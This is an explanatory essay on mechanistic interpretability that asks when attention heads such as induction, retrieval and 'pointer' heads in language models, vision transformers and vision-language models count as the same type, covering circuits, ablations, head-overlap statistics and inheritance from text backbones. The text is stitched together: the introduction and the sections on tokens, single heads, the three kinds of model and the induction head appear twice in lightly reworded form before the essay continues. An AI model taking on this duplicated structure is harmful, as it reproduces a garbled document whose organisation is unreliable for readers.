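# When attention heads in language and vision models count as the same type

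## What does a name such as "induction head" claim about an attention head?

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models and many image models, contain units called attention heads. For each position in the input, a head selects other positions to read from and carries information over from them. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, which develop their roles during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the trained model and name heads by what they seem to do. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. A *retrieval head* attends to the piece of a long input that the answer depends on and passes it on. The related term *attention sink* refers to a token that draws much attention from many positions although it seems to carry little relevant content. These researchers are trying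 to work out the computation inside a trained network, partly in the hope of finding safety problems that the model's output alone would not reveal.

Researchers coined names such as "induction head" for attention heads in language models. They now use these names for heads in vision models too, and it is often unclear how much of the original meaning still applies. That depends on what the name meant for a head in a language model, and explaining this precisely requires describing the parts of a transformer in some detail.

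### Tokens, patches and the residual stream

Before a language model reads a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that almost the same architecture works on images. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and uses the result as a language model uses a word's vector. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 tokens. These enter the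 model as one sequence, left to right and top to bottom, which *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021) calls raster-scan order. So a patch's right-hand neighbour is usually the next token, while the patch directly below it comes 14 places later. A ViT also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence.

From here on the model keeps one vector at each position, whether the input was text or image. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its own result to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream, and they treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and later layers can pick up whatever earlier layers have added. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the update at position k in layer l as

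$$z_k^{l} = z_k^{l-1} + a_k^{l} + m_k^{l}$$

Here z is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention heads add, and m is what an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. An MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions, which is why most names for heads describe a kind of movement.

### One attention head, step by step

A head has four learned matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Take the residual stream vector x_i at position i. The head multiplies it by W_Q to get a query, and it multiplies the vector x_j at each position j by W_K to get a key. The dot product of the query and a key is a score. The softmax function then turns all the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one:

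$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j)}{\sum_{k} \exp(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_k)}$$

(Working models also divide the scores by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.) If three positions score 3, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so a modest lead in score gives one position nearly all the attention. The full table of weights, A, is the attention pattern, which researchers usually draw to show what a head does.

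The drawing leaves out the second half of the work. The head multiplies each x_j by W_V to get a value, adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and multiplies the sum by W_O. The result goes into the residual stream at position i:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices always act in two pairs. The product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product of W_O and W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes given where it attends. To separate the two, one can run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen and study only what the heads write. A head typically works in a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands. Two heads can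 therefore attend to the same token and take different information from it.

Above the first layer, the vectors x that enter the QK circuit include what earlier heads have added, so where a head attends may depend on another head's output. The induction head is the standard example.

### Three kinds of model

Comparing head types across text and images involves three kinds of model, whose differences affect what a head's name can mean.

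A text-only language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its causal mask lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions, so A_ij in the formula above is zero whenever j comes after i. Without the mask, the model could read the next token during training instead of predicting it. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, adds a learned position vector to the residual stream at the start. Other language models feed position only into the queries and keys, so the residual stream carries no position vector.

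A vision transformer trained alone has no causal mask, so any patch can attend to any other. The ViT of Dosovitskiy and colleagues adds a learned position vector for each place in the sequence of patches. These vectors hold no information about rows and columns at the start of training, so the model must learn from examples which patches are neighbours. It is trained to classify images and predicts the category from the class token alone. Its largest training set had 303 million images in 18,000 categories.

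A vision-language model (VLM) generates text about images. It usually joins a vision encoder, often a ViT, to a language model already trained on text, called its language backbone. A connecting layer converts the encoder's patch vectors into vectors that the backbone can process alongside word tokens. The encoder's heads were trained on images, while most of the backbone's heads are inherited from the language model and formed before it received any images. The backbone is still trained to predict text, and it commonly keeps its causal mask and position encoding, although some designs change one or the other for image tokens.

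Nearly every description of a text head uses words like "earlier" and "next", whose meaning is less clear in a ViT. Patch 30 comes before patch 31 only because the software numbered them that way, and a head at either patch can read from the other. The training goal matters as much. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so one can ask whether a head makes a particular next token more likely. An ordinary ViT classifier predicts nothing at its patch positions, so the question has no literal meaning there.

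### The induction head

Suppose a text mentions "the copper kettle" and later repeats "the copper". A language model with an induction head tends to predict "kettle" next. In the usual notation, the head completes the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are.

Elhage and colleagues found these heads in very small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, and worked out how they operate. The mechanism uses two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token into the residual stream, so the stream at "kettle" also carries information about "copper". In the second layer, the induction head builds its keys from this information, while its query at the second "copper" comes from the current token. The query matches the key at "kettle" because the token before "kettle" was "copper".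 The head therefore attends to "kettle", and its OV circuit copies that token into the prediction. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the context, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

Induction requires more than one layer. A head computes each attention score from the contents of only two positions, the one it reads from and the one it writes to, so it can use information about a token's predecessor only if an earlier head has already copied that information to the token's position. Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models.

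Someone who calls a head an induction head can be claiming one or more of three things. The first is that the head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. The second is that the model would lose the ability to continue a sequence it has already seen if the head were removed. The third is that the behaviour comes from a QK circuit that compares the current token with the predecessors of earlier tokens, and an OV circuit that copies.

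In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined an induction head by its behaviour, because nobody could yet read the mechanism off the weights of a large model with MLPs. They acknowledged that earlier work had used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Under their definition, an induction head does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It shows *prefix matching*, meaning that it attends to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current one. It also shows *copying*, meaning that its output raises the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the token it attends to. To score prefix matching, they drew 25 random tokens, repeated the series four times and averaged the attention that went to the correct tokens. The tokens need to be random because on ordinary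 prose a head could score well by attending to words that plausibly come next, without any matching.

This definition covers the first claim and the half of the third about the head's output. It does not cover what the model loses or which circuit computes the match. Olsson and colleagues treated both as findings that had to be established, and the evidence for them is uneven.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 language models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this measure rose suddenly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. (At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th token,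 on a geometric average.) Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither the rise nor induction heads appeared in one-layer models.

Timing alone is weak evidence, since many things may change in the same window. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each head could blend the preceding position's key into the current one, which does what a previous-token head would otherwise have to do. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. I think this supports the mechanism better than the timing does, though mostly for small models, and Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence the same way.

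## What does a name such as "induction head" claim about an attention head?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models and many image models. It contains attention heads, units that select, for each position in the input, other positions to read from, and carry information over from them. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Their roles emerge in training rather than being programmed, and researchers who examine the trained model name heads by what they seem to do. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. A *retrieval head* attends to the piece of a long input that the answer depends on and passes it on. The related term *attention sink* refers to a token, not a head, that draws much attention from many positions although it seems to carry little relevant content. These names come from mechanistic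 interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out the computation inside a trained network, partly in the hope of finding safety problems that the model's output alone would not reveal.

Researchers coined names such as "induction head" for attention heads in language models. They now also use these names for heads in vision models, and it is often unclear how much of the original meaning still applies. That depends on what the name meant for heads in language models, and explaining this meaning requires describing the parts of a transformer in some detail.

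### Tokens, patches and the residual stream

Before a language model reads a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that almost the same architecture works on images. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and then treats the result like a word's vector. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 tokens. The tokens enter the model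 as one sequence, left to right and top to bottom, which *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021) calls raster-scan order. So a patch's right-hand neighbour is usually the next token, while the patch directly below it comes 14 places later. A ViT also adds an extra learned vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence.

From here on the model keeps one vector at each position, whether the input was text or image. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its own result to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream, and they treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and later layers can pick up whatever earlier layers have added. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the update at position k in layer l as

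$$z_k^{l} = z_k^{l-1} + a_k^{l} + m_k^{l}$$

Here z is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention heads add to it, and m is what an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. An MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions, which is why most names for heads describe a kind of movement.

### One attention head, step by step

A head has four learned matrices: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Take the residual stream vector $x_i$ at position i. The head multiplies it by $W_Q$ to get a query, and it multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position j by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query and a key is a score. The softmax function then turns all the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one:

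$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j)}{\sum_{k} \exp(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_k)}$$

(Working models also divide the scores by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.) If three positions score 3, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so a position with a modest lead in score gets nearly all the attention. The whole table of weights, A, is the attention pattern, and it is what researchers usually draw to show what a head does.

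The drawing leaves out the second half of the work. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by $W_V$ to get a value, adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and multiplies the sum by $W_O$. The result goes into the residual stream at position i:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act only in two pairs. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{T} W_K$, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes given where it attends. To separate the two, one can run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen and study only what the heads write. Each head works in a small slice of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore attend to the same token and read different information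 from it.

Above the first layer, however, the vectors that enter the QK circuit already contain what earlier heads have added, so where a head attends may depend on the output of those heads. The induction head is the standard example.

### Three kinds of model

Comparisons of heads across text and images involve three kinds of model, and they differ in ways that affect what a name can mean.

A text-only language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its causal mask lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions, so in the formula above, $A_{ij}$ is zero whenever j comes after i. Without the mask, the model could read the next token directly from the input during training. The model also needs information about token order. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, adds a learned position vector to the residual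 stream at the start. Other language models feed position only into the queries and keys and add no position vector to the residual stream.

A vision transformer trained alone has no causal mask, so any patch can attend to any other. The ViT of Dosovitskiy and colleagues adds a learned position vector for each position in the patch sequence. These vectors initially hold no information about rows and columns, so the model has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours. It is trained to name an image's category from the class token alone. The largest training set had 303 million images in 18,000 categories.

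A vision-language model (VLM) produces text about images. The usual design joins a vision encoder, often a ViT, to a language model already trained on text, called the language backbone. A connecting layer converts the encoder's patch vectors into vectors that the backbone can process alongside word tokens. The encoder's heads were trained on images, while the backbone's are inherited heads, which formed during the earlier text training, though further training may have altered them. The backbone is still trained to predict text, and it usually keeps its causal mask and position encoding, although some designs change one or the other for image tokens.

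Words like "earlier" and "next", which appear in nearly every description of a text head, lose some of their meaning in a ViT. Patch 30 comes before patch 31 only because the software numbered them that way, and a head can read from patch 31 at patch 30 as easily as from patch 30 at patch 31. The training goal matters as much. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so we can ask whether a head makes a particular next token more likely. That question has no literal meaning at the patch positions of an ordinary ViT classifier, because the model predicts nothing there.

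### The induction head

If a text mentions "the copper kettle" and later reaches "the copper" again, a language model with an induction head will tend to predict "kettle". In the usual notation, the head completes the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are.

Elhage and colleagues found these heads in very small transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs, and worked out how they operate. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token into the residual stream. The stream at "kettle" therefore also records that the previous token was "copper". The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from this information. At the second "copper", its query comes from the current token and matches the key at "kettle", so the head attends there and its OV circuit copies "kettle" into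 the prediction. When the current token has not occurred earlier in the context, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

This requires at least two layers. A head computes each attention score from the contents of only two positions, the one it reads from and the one it writes to, so the score can depend on a token's predecessor only if a head in an earlier layer has already copied that information to the token's position.

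Calling a head an induction head may imply up to three claims. The first is that the head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. The second is that without the head, the model loses the ability to continue a sequence that has already occurred. The third is that the head produces this behaviour through a QK circuit that compares the current token with the predecessors of earlier ones, and an OV circuit that copies.

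Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, were unusually explicit about which of these they took as the definition. They acknowledged that earlier work had used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Because the mechanism is much harder to read off the weights of a large model with MLPs, they defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must show *prefix matching*, attending to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current one, and *copying*, raising the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the token it attends to. To score prefix matching, they drew 25 random tokens, repeated the series four times and averaged the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. The randomness matters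 because on ordinary prose a head could score well just by attending to words that plausibly come next, without any matching.

This definition covers the first claim and the half of the third about the head's output. It doesn't specify what the model loses without the head or which circuit computes the match. Olsson and colleagues treated both as still to be shown, and their evidence is uneven.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 language models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose suddenly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. (A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability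 at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average.) Induction heads formed in the same window. In one-layer models they never formed, and in-context learning barely developed.

Timing alone is weak evidence, since many things may change in the same window. A further experiment therefore altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key of the preceding position into the key of the current one, which a model otherwise needs a previous-token head to do. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. This supports the mechanism better than the timing does, but it is weaker evidence for large models, where other mechanisms could also be at work.

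The strongest evidence came from ablation, which means disabling a head to see what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, one head at a time. In small models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, because the compute required rises steeply with size. The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in a model of 13 billion parameters is therefore correlational. They acknowledged a possible alternative explanation, in which other heads that build on earlier heads form at the same time and also contribute to in-context learning.

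The mechanism varies even among language models. In the small models whose weights they could read, every induction head relied on the previous-token head mechanism described above. GPT-2 seems to produce the same behaviour differently. An earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies that occurrence's position vector. The induction head shifts this position forward by one in its query and attends to the token there. Both mechanisms attend to "kettle" and copy it. The second works only in models that add position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, unlike the models that Olsson and colleagues trained.

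Heads that pass the behavioural test don't all do the same job, either. Olsson and colleagues picked out three in the 13-billion-parameter model. One repeats earlier text verbatim, and scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another helps to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that should come next, and scores 0.85 and 0.20. The third recognises which of several templates a line of text follows, and scores 0.94 and 0.69. Judged only by prefix matching, which measures attention, the translation head is a better induction head than the one that repeats text. Olsson and colleagues guess that its copying score is low because later layers have to process its output further.

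Even when a name applies, it may describe only part of what a head does. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution remained. For a previous-token head, a rule that always attends one place back recovered 99% of the contribution. For an induction head, exact matching plus attention to the first token recovered about 65%, and a rule for matching two tokens in a row added another 10%. The remaining quarter or so fell outside the textbook description of an induction head, even though a two-layer model is about the simplest that can have one.

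Later surveys have often needed a quicker test. Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* mapped induction heads in about 40 open models by feeding each model repeated random tokens and measuring how much attention each head paid to the token after the previous copy of the current token. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it tests only the first claim, and on such a map GPT-2's heads look like those of other models.

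### What "universal" meant

Olsson and colleagues discussed their result in terms of universality, the idea that different models develop the same features and circuits. The idea came from earlier interpretability work on image networks with a different design, called convolutional networks. It mattered in practice because findings about one network are much more useful if they hold for others. Anatomists, likewise, would have little reason to study more than humans and a few domestic animals if every species had an unrelated anatomy.

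They also distinguished recurring attention patterns from recurring circuits, a distinction that later uses of the term tend to lose. Research on language models had long assumed that certain attention patterns, such as the previous-token pattern, recur from model to model. Olsson and colleagues wanted to claim that the circuits recur too. But in their own GPT-2 observation, the pattern recurs and the circuit seemingly does not. Their models varied in size, architecture and, to some extent, training data, but all were text models with a causal mask, and each was trained only once.

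Variengien and Winsor use "universal" in a coarser sense, to describe how layers divide a task. In 18 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, the middle layers process the question and the late layers retrieve the answer from the context. Two models could share this pattern even if their individual heads had nothing in common.

Elhage and colleagues mentioned in passing that vision models often contain heads that attend at a fixed offset in the two-dimensional image grid, and they compared these heads to the previous-token head. The comparison is based on attention patterns.

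### Three questions about two heads

Take one head in one model and a second head in another. The claim that they are the same type can mean a yes to any of these:

1. Give both heads inputs in which the same relation holds between positions, such as a stretch that occurs twice. Do they put their attention on corresponding positions, clearly more than other heads in their own models do?
2. Disable each head in its own model by the same method. Do the two models lose the same ability while keeping their others, and lose more of it than after the ablation of layer-matched random heads (a control set drawn at random, with the same number of heads in each layer)?
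3. Do the two QK circuits select positions by the same rule, and do the two OV circuits do the same thing to what they read, once one allows for the different coordinates in which separately trained models store information?

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A language model reads the tokens k m p k, and a ViT receives a strip of four patches in which the last repeats the first. At the last position, a head in each model puts 0.9 of its attention on the second position, just after the earlier copy, so the heads match exactly on the first question. But the text head's OV circuit copies what it reads, so the model predicts m, whereas the image head's OV circuit writes the same vector whatever it reads, and later layers use that vector as a sign that the texture repeats. Disabling the text head stops the language model from completing repeated strings, while disabling the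 image head makes the ViT confuse striped cloth with plain. The answer to the second question is therefore no, as is the answer to the part of the third that concerns the OV circuits.

Conversely, two heads can match on the second question but attend to different tokens. In a two-layer model whose induction head depends on a single previous-token head, removing either one should destroy the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence, although one attends to the preceding token and the other to a token that may be hundreds of places back. Even this match depends on how the heads are removed. In most of their ablations, Olsson and colleagues froze all attention patterns before removing a head, so that the removal could not change where later heads attend. Under that procedure, the induction head's keys no longer matter, and removing the previous-token head would have little visible effect.

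## Is it one head reading two kinds of input, or two heads trained apart?

Asking whether a language head and a vision head are the same type assumes that they are separate heads. In a vision-language model, they may be a single head that formed during text training and now also receives image tokens. The term "vision head" covers this case and two others, and the same evidence has to be interpreted differently in each.

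Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, is a VLM that Alibaba built from its text-only model Qwen3-8B. Its backbone has 36 layers of 32 heads, 1,152 in all, and each has a predecessor at the same position in Qwen3-8B. Comparing a head with its predecessor therefore means comparing the same head at a later and an earlier stage.

InternVL3.5-8B, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also starts from Qwen3-8B, but its vision encoder and image training differ from those of Qwen3-VL-8B. A head in its backbone and the corresponding head in Qwen3-VL-8B started as the same Qwen3-8B head and were then trained separately.

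Both VLMs also have heads inside their vision encoders, and these heads were never part of a language model. If one of them resembles a text head, shared history can't explain the resemblance. The same is true of heads in a ViT that classifies images without a language model.

It helps to trace the ancestry of attention heads separately for each part of a model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same kind of vision encoder on different backbones, so their encoder heads may share an origin even though their backbone heads do not.

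### What a head's number can show

Studies of inheritance usually identify a head by its layer and its number within that layer. Layers run in a fixed order, so the layer number indicates roughly how much processing has come before. The number within the layer is arbitrary, because all the heads in a layer read the same vectors and the layer adds up their outputs. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that reordering the heads doesn't change the layer's output at all, as long as each head's four matrices stay together. Two training runs that start from different random weights could therefore produce the same heads in a different order.

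Further training of a finished model starts from existing weights and usually changes them only slightly. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention weights of Vicuna-7B, a text model, with those of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, two VLMs built on it. The average difference, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was about 0.03, compared with about 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, a separately trained text model.

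They also gave each head a Truth Score. They trained a linear classifier on the head's output at the end of an answer to distinguish answers that fit the context from invented ones, and used its accuracy on held-out examples as the score. Scores in base models and their multimodal descendants correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 when both were probed with comparable data. With different datasets for the text model and the VLM, the correlation was still 0.51 to 0.64 in the Vicuna family. Between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, it was 0.04 to 0.08.

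The last figure is not enough to support Choi and colleagues' conclusion that separately pretrained models do not universally share truthful heads. The correlation apparently pairs heads by their position in the model, so it could be near zero even if every truthful head in Vicuna-7B had a good counterpart at a different position in Mistral-7B. The weight comparison has the same problem. Shuffling the heads within each layer of Vicuna-7B would not change the model's outputs, but this measure would place the shuffled model far from the original. The small differences within a family are informative, but the large ones between families may partly reflect the arbitrary numbering of heads.

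Their explanation for why truthful heads survive also has little support. They observe that image training changes the early layers most, and that 16 of LLaVA-1.5's top 20 truthful heads lie in layers 10 to 31. But those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so about 14 of the 20 would fall there by chance.

Finding counterparts in unrelated models requires matching heads by what they do. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) gives a procedure for text models. It records each head's output before multiplication by $W_O$, correlates the features of every pair of heads, and picks the one-to-one pairing with the best total fit. This always returns a pairing, even when some heads have no real counterpart, so each pair needs checking. The procedure also requires feeding both models the same inputs, which isn't possible for a language model and an ordinary ViT.

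### How much overlap chance would produce

For models that do share ancestry, researchers typically rank the heads in each model for some behaviour and count how many of the top heads have the same address. Suppose the two top sets were random draws of K and M heads from N. Each of the K heads would have a probability of M/N of being in the other set, so the expected overlap is KM/N. For sets of 100 and of 58 among 1,152 heads, this gives

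$$\frac{100 \times 100}{1152} \approx 8.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{58 \times 58}{1152} \approx 2.9$$

Two random sets of 100 heads would thus share about 9, and two random sets of 58 would share about 3. For the sets of 100, the standard deviation is about 2.7, so an overlap above 20 would be very rare.

This baseline is too low if the heads cluster in certain layers. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the heads of four VLMs by how reliably they attend to the one image, among several, that a question is about. In each model, 71 to 82 of the top 100 "pointer heads" lie in the same ten layers. If two models had only this distribution over layers in common, and the heads were otherwise random, they would share about 17 to 21 of their top 100. This overlap is the better baseline for claims about individual heads.

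### From a language model to its VLM

In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B, its direct vision-language descendant. They ranked each model's heads by how much attention goes from the question to the passage containing the answer, using 128 text-only examples so that the same test would work on both models. Of the top 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B (5% of the total), 46 were already in the top 58 of Qwen3-8B, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

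Some of the 58 heads would probably differ even if the same model were measured twice. When Li and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-8B several times on separate small samples, the top sets for text agreed on only about 95% of heads, or 55 of 58. Those samples came from a different retrieval task, so 55 is an approximate ceiling. Still, the comparison suggests that Alibaba's further training moved roughly nine more heads out of the top set than remeasurement alone would. Some of these may have fallen only just below the cutoff.

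They found a similar overlap, 34 of 39, in Google's Gemma 3 12B before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). This is weaker evidence about images, because Google had already included images in the earlier version's pretraining. The overlap expected by chance is also higher than the formula would give for the whole model, because they searched only the layers whose heads can attend across the full context.

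Both figures concern retrieval from text, so they show only that heads kept an old role. For one head to read two kinds of input, it must also retrieve from images. Across the six VLMs that Li and colleagues examined, only about half of the top text heads were also top image heads, so "one head reading two kinds of input" describes many inherited heads but not all of them.

An intervention by Choi and colleagues gives some further support. They scaled the output of each head in a VLM so that heads with higher Truth Scores contributed more. With scores obtained from Vicuna-7B on text alone, the share of LLaVA-1.5's caption sentences that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. With scores obtained from LLaVA-1.5 itself, it fell only to 21.6%. So a ranking made before any image training was useful for images, at least in this model. The benefit was less consistent in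 Qwen2.5-VL-Omni, where the base model's scores slightly reduced the share of such sentences but raised the proportion of invented objects among all object mentions from 5.3% to 5.9%.

### Two VLMs on one backbone

Park, Yu and colleagues compared the top 100 pointer heads of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B and found 86 in common. The two developers used different vision encoders and image data, so the shared backbone probably largely determined which heads became pointer heads. The 4B versions of the two models, which share a smaller backbone, have 80 in common.

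The comparisons across sizes complicate this reading:

| Models compared | Backbone | Shared pointer heads, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B | same | 86 |
| InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B | same | 80 |
| InternVL3.5-8B and InternVL3.5-4B | different | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | different | 85 |
| InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | different | 82 |
| InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B | different | 75 |

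Head 10 of layer 21 ranks first in all four models. If the 4B and 8B backbones had started from independent random weights, the addresses should agree no better than the 17 to 21 calculated above. The two backbones may have a common origin, for instance if Alibaba initialised one from the other. Something else in their training might also tie roles to head numbers, and we can't tell from the overlaps alone which explanation is right. Either way, the figure of 86 doesn't isolate the effect of a shared backbone, because pairs classed as having different backbones score almost as high, and three of them score higher than the 4B pair.

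*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer contrast. It identifies "visual retrieval heads", which attend to the image region that a phrase describes while the model writes out the region's coordinates, and lists the top 20 for several models. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share 18 of their top 20. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which both use the older Qwen2.5-7B backbone, share 15. For either pair, the overlap expected by chance is less than one head.

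Their lists also allow the reverse comparison, with the same encoder and different backbones. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share no addresses in their top 20. The control is imperfect because one backbone has 28 layers of 28 heads and the other has 36 layers of 32, so layer 19 is not equally deep in both. Still, the result suggests that the agreement in the other pairs comes from the backbone, not the vision encoder.

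Park, Choi and colleagues then took the top 20 addresses from one VLM and disabled the heads at those addresses in another with the same backbone. They tested Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, which both use a Llama 3 backbone. Disabling the heads at the other model's top addresses reduced Magma-8B's accuracy at locating described objects from 68.8% to 0.0%, and LLaVA-NeXT's from 85.8% to 5.8%. Disabling 20 random heads generally had little effect in the models they tested.

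For a pair of models that shares 18 of its top 20 heads, this test is almost the same as disabling the model's own top heads, so one would expect a similar result. Beyond the overlap itself, the test provides evidence that the shared heads matter in both models. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* calls such heads "architecturally shared", which is slightly misleading, because two models with identical architectures can have heads with the same function at different addresses. The addresses match here because the models share trained weights.

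### Common descent and independent resemblance

The biological distinction between homology and analogy fits this problem well. A human arm and a bat's wing are homologous because both species inherited the corresponding bones from a common ancestor. A bat's wing and a dragonfly's wing are analogous because they both serve for flight but arose separately, through convergent evolution, and have quite different structures.

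A bat's wing and a bird's wing are homologous as forelimbs, but flight evolved separately in the two lineages. Similarly, matching heads in two VLMs built on the same language model descend from the same text head, but each developer trained its model on images separately. The heads' shared role in image retrieval may have developed twice from a starting point that favoured it.

When one model is trained from another's weights, it makes sense to look for a head's counterpart at the same layer and head index first. A measurement on the original model is also a reasonable guess about the later one, which is how Choi and colleagues used their scores. But the head may not have kept its function, and even if it has, it may not perform that function on images, so both need testing.

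Two VLMs that share a backbone, such as Qwen3-8B, give two observations of image training but only one of the text training that produced the backbone. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* reports small sets of causally important heads in eleven VLMs built on eight backbones. The eleven models therefore provide at most eight independent cases of how a backbone develops, and fewer if some of the backbones are related.

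If a ViT trained only on images developed a head that works like a text induction head, this would suggest that the task or the transformer design favours that solution. We could then expect to find it in models that nobody has examined yet. Finding such a head in a second VLM built on the same backbone would be much weaker evidence, because both VLMs' heads start from the same pretrained weights.

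On the other hand, if two heads came to resemble each other independently, we can't assume that they work the same way in detail. Octopus and human eyes both have a lens and a retina, but in the human eye the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit. In the octopus they run behind the retina and leave no blind spot. Assuming shared details could be a mistake even within text, since GPT-2's induction heads attend as other induction heads do but seem to find the token in a different way.

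### Models trained on text and images from the start

The inheritance argument applies only to models built from a text-only model, and some are not. Meta trained Chameleon, released in 2024, from scratch on sequences that mix text and image tokens. If a head in such a model handles both kinds of token, it may have learned the two roles together or one before the other. Finding out which would require copies of the model saved during training.

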